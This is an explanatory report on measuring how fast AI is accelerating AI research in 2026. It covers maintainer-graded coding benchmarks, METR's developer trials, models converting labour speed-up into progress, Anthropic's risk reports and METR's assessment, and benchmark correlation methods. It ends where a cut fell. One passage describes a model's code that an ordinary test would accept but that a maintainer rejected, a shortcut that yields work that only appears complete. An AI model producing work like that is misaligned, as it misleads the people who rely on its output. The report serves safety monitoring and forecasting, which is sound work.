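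Newer benchmarks try to grade code as a project's maintainers would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the coding company Cognition launched in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining quality criteria it meets. In one check, the marking software runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty program. The tests should fail there, because if they pass, they are not testing the problem the model was supposed to fix.

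One task was to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would accept the code. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the remaining lines will still go to the screen. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the code.

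Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and less explicit instructions than the previous version. For example, a prompt may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The stricter marking also separates models that had scored similarly. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version (54.6% to 47.5%) and by 19 on the new one (45.5% to 26.3%).

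Models have scored near 50% when the measure is whether a maintainer would accept the work, compared with zero out of 15 in METR's first review, although the tasks and the marking differ. The models have clearly become more useful, but these scores don't measure how much faster they make people. Measuring that requires an experiment with human participants.

### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, most no longer than two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with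 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. They had therefore overestimated their own speed by about half (1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.5). Outsiders did no better, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, which had very large projects, high standards, and developers who already knew the code well. They cautioned that the result might not hold elsewhere or for later models. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect remains more relevant than the slowdown itself, because companies still rely heavily on asking their staff how much AI helps.

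METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the method as a promising source of early warning that AI is automating AI research. That August, METR began a second round with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By the time METR (2026) published the results in February, it no longer trusted the method.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
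|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a modest speed-up, and both intervals include zero. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though they could choose their own tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

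One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose that half of someone's tasks are like that, and that the other half take 2 hours either way. Ten tasks would take 110 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes this person more than five times as fast. But if the developer withholds the first kind of task from the experiment, it will show no speed-up. This bias grows as AI improves, because better tools give people more reason to withhold tasks, so uplift studies with this bias are a poor early warning.

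Developers who ran several agents at once also could not easily say how long any one task had taken. Some developers abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. A few of the problems could have made the estimated speed-up too high. For example, some developers picked different kinds of task when they had AI, so the hours saved may have been on less valuable work. METR judged that, on balance, the problems made the estimate too low.

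*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-examines the data and estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. Estimates range from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, and assumptions chosen to favour a large effect give about 20%. But these adjusted estimates rely on tasks the developers submitted, and the largest gains may well be in the tasks they held back.

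METR is considering several replacement designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay would probably lose fewer participants. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would also prevent withholding, but more of the keenest AI users would refuse to take part, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also looking at transcripts of people's work with agents, which avoids randomisation but therefore provides no comparison group.

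### From labour speed-up to acceleration factor

Even a perfect uplift study would measure only the labour speed-up. Estimating the acceleration factor from that requires a model of how research turns into progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the simplest useful model, working backwards from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

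She first separates computing power from software. If each accounted for half of past progress and AI speeds up only software, then software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, and five times as fast to triple it.

The second step separates the effect of research labour from that of experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas form. If experiment compute is fixed, the pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

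Under the same assumptions, a large labour speed-up produces a small change in progress. If researchers work twice as fast, software improves √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Computing power keeps growing at its old pace, so the acceleration factor is the average of 1 and 1.41, or about 1.2.

In general, if *w* is the share of past progress that came from software, *L* the labour speed-up and *a* the weight of labour in software research, the acceleration factor is:

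A = (1 − *w*) + *w* · *L*^*a*

Both *w* and *a* are uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Software's share *w* | Labour's weight *a* | Acceleration from 2× labour | Labour speed-up needed for 2× progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 9 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 6.3 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 7.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 39 |

Cotra thinks software would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because AI may not be causing all of the acceleration. Squaring the wider range gives her roughly 4 to 9 times the labour. In the last row of the table, where experiments matter much more than researchers, doubling progress needs a labour speed-up of about 39 times, so any plausible gain in staff productivity today would barely affect the pace.

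In the table, a labour speed-up means that everyone works faster at everything, including thinking and reading. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in each other's way and some work has to be done in sequence.

The conversion also assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research input as the last. After one extra doubling, a company that wants to keep up the new pace with the same experiment compute needs 1.5², or 2.25, times as much labour, which raises a ninefold requirement to about twentyfold. Cotra settles on a requirement of about tenfold for Anthropic in late 2026 and calls this very uncertain. She argues more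 broadly that the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, so if the speed-up stayed constant, the acceleration would fade.

Another assumption is that AI does not lead the company to buy more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this unlikely, because faster researchers have more experiments worth running. With his weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, researchers who work three times as fast improve software 1.8 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same, and three times as fast if the company triples that too. An observer who credited the whole threefold gain to labour would infer that researchers were working more than seven times as fast.

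METR's estimate came with a guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which by Cotra's simplest conversion would need a labour speed-up of nearly 6 times. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute. One could object that AI deserves some of the credit for that compute, since the company bought it because of AI. Separating AI's contribution from that of extra compute matters for early warning because a speed-up that depends on buying chips can stop when no more are available.

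Converting a labour speed-up into an acceleration factor shrinks errors, and converting back enlarges them. With software's share and labour's weight both at a half, labour speed-ups of 5 and 10 give acceleration factors of 1.6 and 2.1, so a survey that is wrong by a factor of two still gives a usable forecast. But METR's plausible range for the acceleration factor, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to labour speed-ups from about 2.6 to 25, so measuring progress reveals rather little about how fast researchers are working. Measured labour speed-ups would predict progress fairly well if the assumptions are right, but nobody has established that they are.

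### Why code output overstates research speed

Companies can measure how much code they produce far more easily than how fast their research moves. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first time horizon paper, has analysed what this might mean for research speed, though he presents the analysis as his own opinion and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

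Kwa supposes that coding used to take half of a researcher's working day and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, total research output rises with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If coding had taken 30% of the day, the figure would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

How much a given increase in code raises research output hardly depends on whether code can replace other work, such as thinking about what to try next, because people change how they spend their time. For example, one researcher might code 23 times as fast as before but need a lot of thinking for each piece of code. Coding then shrinks to about 17% of the day, but the researcher still produces eight times as much code, and research output rises by a factor of about 2.7. Another might code not quite five times as fast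 but be able to replace much of the thinking with quick trials. Coding then grows to 83% of the day, which also produces eight times as much code, and research output rises by a factor of about 2.9. Someone who measured only coding speed would have concluded that the first researcher gained almost five times as much as the second.

The eightfold figure also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then at most double code output, because coding used to take half the day.

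All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure for code output by 1.8, near the middle of that range, reduces it to 4.4 times the old level and the estimated research speed-up to 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth in output, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

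People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Some of it is barely useful, and some goes into products that earn money but don't improve the next model. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, the square root of which is 1.6. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and people may code more than they should because it has become more fun.

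Kwa nonetheless thinks that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with about 2.5 as a reasonable guess. His colleague's objection seems at least as strong, since it takes only two ordinary faults in the data to bring the figure below 2. On the other side, the calculation gives AI no credit for helping with anything except code. Either way, the research speed-up is a fraction of the eightfold headline, and the effect on progress is smaller again. This is what Anthropic's figures become if one takes every line at face value and applies the square-root assumptions at each step:

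| Quarter | Code output | Research speed-up | Software progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.13 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× | 1.28 |
| Spring 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.7× | 1.34 |

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, code output more than tripled, while the implied pace of progress rose by about a fifth. A company tracking its code output would have needed three uncertain conversions to estimate the effect on the pace of progress.

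### Which measures anyone has checked against progress

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026 is a useful comparison for these predictions, though it is a single estimate for one company.

The estimate from code output is in the right direction but too low. The acceleration factor of 1.34 for the spring is at the bottom of METR's plausible range, and any allowance for padded or low-value code lowers it further. Anthropic may have gained a lot from AI outside coding, bought more experiment compute, or sped up further over the summer. Any of these would close the gap, so the comparison cannot test the conversion.

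The developer trial was a worse warning. In METR's most favourable result from late 2025, tasks took 18% less time, which means developers worked 1.22 times as fast and implies an acceleration factor of about 1.05. Anyone relying on that result in February 2026 would have expected almost no acceleration. However, METR said when it published the result that the true speed-up was probably higher, and the trial measured open-source volunteers rather than Anthropic's researchers.

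Staff estimates come closest to predicting faster progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, near the 10 that she thinks is needed to double the pace of AI progress. This match is weak evidence because a wide range of speed-ups would give a similar result. Before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, every answer from 6 to 16 gives an acceleration factor between 1.7 and 2.5, and METR would have regarded any of those as plausible. The staff could be wrong by half, as the developers in the trial were, and their estimate would still appear to agree. METR (2026) also judged in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

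METR and Cognition checked task scores differently, by comparing them with what maintainers would accept, which shows whether the work is usable. None of these studies compares a model's score with how fast its developer went on to improve its models. A rising score is itself a sign of progress, so a steeper trend in time horizons may show that progress is already accelerating. Whether a high score today predicts faster progress next year is still untested.

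Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that several together can offset one another's errors. The measures here err in different directions, since the trial's estimate is too low and the staff estimates are probably too high. But averaging them would not supply the missing weights for labour and experiment compute. Finding those weights would require comparing labour and compute figures from several quarters, preferably at more than one company, with the progress that followed.

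## What Anthropic's internal data showed in 2026

Nobody has yet published such a series of figures, but Anthropic came closest in 2026. Over the year it released staff surveys, code figures and a measure of how fast its models were improving, and METR checked several of its conclusions against non-public data. In February the company thought its progress was holding steady. By November it had told prospective investors that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This is the best-documented test so far of whether internal data can serve as a warning, because people had to interpret each figure before they knew what would follow.

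### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The judgement covered AI and other fields such as robotics, energy and cyberwarfare, but Anthropic examined only AI research, which it understood best and used as an "early proxy" for the other fields.

Anthropic used rule-out tests for this purpose. As with the back-up test Davidson proposed, it is reassuring if a model fails them, but a pass proves little. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated one set of tests. On another it scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for an entry-level researcher, and the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604. In a sense this was the first warning of the episode, but it could not show how close the danger was.

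Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model could not manage vague, week-long tasks and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

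Anthropic also tracked its pace of progress by estimating how much extra computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, though it had low confidence in this.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

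Much of the criticism concerned the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff could all have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Anthropic also told staff on the form that the survey was a main input for ruling out a higher safety level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and said that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

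METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that AI could not replace its researchers, but METR said AI might accelerate progress long before it could. Progress could become much faster if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR recommended tracking measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of training algorithms and spending on research inputs.

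The review ran from early March to late April and came out in May. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

### The bend in April

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card that accompanied Mythos Preview. It drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company plotted its models' scores over time, keeping only models that beat all their predecessors, and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, and it estimates the acceleration factor.

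The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the second line began. A single strong model can produce a spread like that. Suppose a company's models gain one point a month for years, and then a new model gains eight points in two months. The pace is four times the old one if measured from the previous model, but only 1.75 times (14 points in eight months) if measured from a model released eight months before the new one.

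Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated, but gave four reasons to think that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to particular advances, which the people responsible said they had made without much help from AI. The company conceded that this was the reason it could support least in public, because the details were commercially useful research. Outside reviewers received more detail.

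Another reason was that Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. This matters for early warning because a model that speeds up research raises AECI scores only through its successors, so the index lags behind AI's contribution to research by at least one generation.

Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger, which implies staff would need to be about 40 times as productive. Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. On inspection, its contributions were real but smaller, and in some cases it had carried out a person's idea.

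Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The tests it had used to rule out crossing the threshold could no longer do so. In one test, the model made a program run 399 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. An outside tester found that the model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two.

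In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave even odds that it could with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not ask follow-up questions this time. The share giving a worrying answer was about the same as in February's survey before the follow-ups, even though the AECI had jumped. Either the survey was insensitive, or the jump came from abilities that do little to help a model replace a researcher.

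Later evidence at first suggested a one-off jump. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. It placed its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, only one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. People following public models in the spring therefore had good reason to doubt that the pace had changed permanently.

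### The threshold and the August report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
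- It is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause of the doubling.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The policy also gives three reasons why Anthropic tests only AI research: current models are probably strongest there, it is easier to assess than other fields, and faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The first and third reasons are the two routes described earlier from research ability to other dangers, but the policy offers no data for either.

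At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep a searchable log of all important AI development work, and check alignment regularly. The company recommends that the whole industry go further and protect against theft by leading states, but says it cannot promise to do this alone. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter precautions might be sensible.

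In August the company published its next risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarizes the public version, which said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast. METR had the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

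According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had a reason to err on the low side. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and no one can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. A doubling that Anthropic only expects would also meet the threshold, so the company left out the sentence readers most needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

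Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* is more favourable. He found some of the August report alarming, but thought Anthropic had revealed a great deal it had no duty to disclose.

Public warnings grew stronger in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, arguing that AI was doing more and more of the work of developing its successors. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more that month, and that the card for one of the company's smaller Haiku models put it at about 1.7 times.

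### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

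The team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It learned when each one became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change otherwise. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting rise look more likely.

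METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, which affects the estimate less than the choice of method does. Under different assumptions about, for example, the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

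With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 overstates the acceleration, while the second would make the 1.4 less reliable. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

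Most of the team nonetheless settled on an estimate of about double the old pace for well-specified tasks, based partly on non-public evidence. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its report of this estimate with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

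METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation of the April bend. By October, it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Money may have helped too. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that this growth pays for more computing power.

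METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another finding, that nothing obvious stood in the way of further acceleration over the next year. The material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence about possible bottlenecks.

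### The redactions

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed METR's key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In May, METR had recommended algorithmic efficiency as one of the more forward-looking measures. The public did receive the AECI in November, but it lags behind AI's contribution.

Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were commercially sensitive. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

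The safety argument for redaction has some merit, because a warning that described how Anthropic became faster could help its competitors do the same and so bring the danger closer. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

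Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### The statement of 10 November

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the US filing a company makes before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

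Anthropic did not concede that its current models had doubled the pace of progress. Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that the company had already crossed the threshold. The two positions are closer than they look, because under the policy an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The baselines also differ. The policy's is the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly, while METR's is March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, progress could have doubled by METR's measure but not by the policy's.

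### What researchers had expected

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's, and has a central figure of 1.9. Greenblatt had expected between a sixth and a third of the extra progress implied by that central figure.

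His forecast looks more accurate if it was about AI's contribution alone. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it sped up progress by about 1.7 times, which is still well above his range. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share was below half, the speedup from AI was under 1.45 times, and the forecast was only somewhat low.

Anthropic's reasoning in April was off in the same direction. It implied that staff would need to be about 40 times as productive for AI to double the pace. In informal emoji polls in October, staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. But if that figure is roughly right, and AI accounted for most of the doubling in pace, that took a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic had estimated. As the previous section showed, the weights used to convert productivity into pace are uncertain enough to allow either figure.

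Forecasts of faster progress were more accurate. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He was not surprised, and argues that people inside the companies had been saying as much for some time. Outsiders who discounted those statements could judge only from the public models, which were consistent with a single jump.

### Which figures moved first

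The earliest sign was a rise in code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But when the rise in output began, no one could have known whether it would affect the pace of progress, and the company published this history only in 2026.

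Staff estimates rose next to the measures of progress as follows. The surveys used different questions and samples, so only the direction is reliable.

| 2026 | How much faster staff said AI made them | Pace of model progress against the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2× (median of 16 people) | "Relatively steady" |
| April | About 4× (average) | 1.86× to 4.3×, depending on the starting point |
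| October | About 12× (informal polls) | About 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |

Staff estimates of their own speed-up rose throughout, while the results of surveys about replacing researchers barely changed between February and April. Anthropic had based its February conclusion on the replacement question. If Anthropic could ask only one survey question for early warning, this record suggests asking staff how much faster they work, even though their answers are probably too high.

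The threshold depended on the pace of progress, and people were late to recognise that the pace had changed. METR dates the change to October 2025. Four months later, Anthropic still thought progress was relatively steady. The change became visible in April, six months after it began. In August, Anthropic privately thought that AI might have doubled the pace of progress. In November, 13 months after the change began, it said publicly that it had met the threshold. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since a change of slope takes several models to confirm, and AI may not have been the main cause at first. But Anthropic had already judged a doubling plausible three months before its public statement.

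None of this checked the figures against a danger outside AI research. In its May review, METR said that AI research was probably a good early proxy for research in other fields, but that Anthropic should argue the point explicitly. It suggested comparing models with human experts in each field, running trials of how much AI helps people there, or asking specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR lacked expertise in weapons and hacking, so it did not investigate the claim deeply.

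One document reported Mythos Preview's results on both AI research and hacking, so the two can be compared. On AI research, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and did not greatly change the risk. But it called the model a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and for that reason restricted access to selected partners. It did this seven months before declaring that it had met its AI research threshold.

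## Whether abilities in different fields rise together for a common reason

Mythos Preview beat earlier models at both AI research and hacking, but one model is not enough evidence to tell why. Anthropic may have found a way to make its models better at everything, or its staff may have improved each ability separately. If one change improved every ability, a jump in AI research scores is a reason to expect jumps in untested dangerous abilities too. Otherwise, the jump is only a reason to ask which other abilities the company has been working on.

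### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs. For each pair, Epoch AI ranked the models that had taken both tests and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so model rankings were nearly as similar across categories as within them.

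Some of these pairs had only five models in common. With so few, two unrelated tests will correlate at 0.7 or more about one time in nine by chance. Taking the median of 105 pairs evens out much of this chance variation. A bigger problem, which the median doesn't fix, is that the models come from different years. The time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

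### The trap of a shared trend

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and tests each one on AI research and on knowledge of weapons. Both scores rise by about 10 points per release but are otherwise unrelated.

| Release | AI research score | Trend | Difference | Weapons score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | +4 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 28 | 30 | −2 | 24 | 20 | +4 |
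| 3 | 36 | 40 | −4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 50 | −2 | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| 5 | 64 | 60 | +4 | 52 | 50 | +2 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95, but their differences from trend have a correlation of zero, because the products of the two differences in each row (−8, −8, 0, 8 and 8) sum to zero. Someone who saw the fifth model's research score and expected an unusually high weapons score would have been right only by luck, since the first model was just as far above trend in research but was below trend on weapons.

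An analyst can remove the shared time trend by fitting a line to each score over time, subtracting it, and correlating what remains. But this can also remove real progress, because later models come with better data, algorithms and training, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?*. If successive improvements raised every ability at a steady rate, subtracting the trend would remove the evidence for a shared cause. The link between abilities is therefore probably weaker than the raw correlation suggests, but it may be stronger than the corrected one suggests.

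### Principal components

A dozen benchmarks make 66 pairs to compare, so researchers usually summarise them with principal component analysis. With only two tests, each model can be plotted as a point, with one test along each axis. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, and the second is at right angles to it. The thinner the cloud, the larger the share of the total spread, or variance, that lies along the first component. Each extra test adds a dimension to the cloud, but the idea is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible.

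If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and each test counts equally, the first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Five unrelated tests give a share of one-fifth, and five tests that correlate at 0.7 give 76%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied the method to the data behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scored high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. The weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

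The second component was much weaker, and only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, which involve tasks with many steps, such as 0.42 for The Agent Company and 0.35 for OSWorld. It gave negative weights to tests of vision and hard mathematics, including −0.35 for VideoMME and −0.26 for FrontierMath's hardest tier. A colleague of Burnham said the component was simply Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

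### Correlations before and after removing the trend

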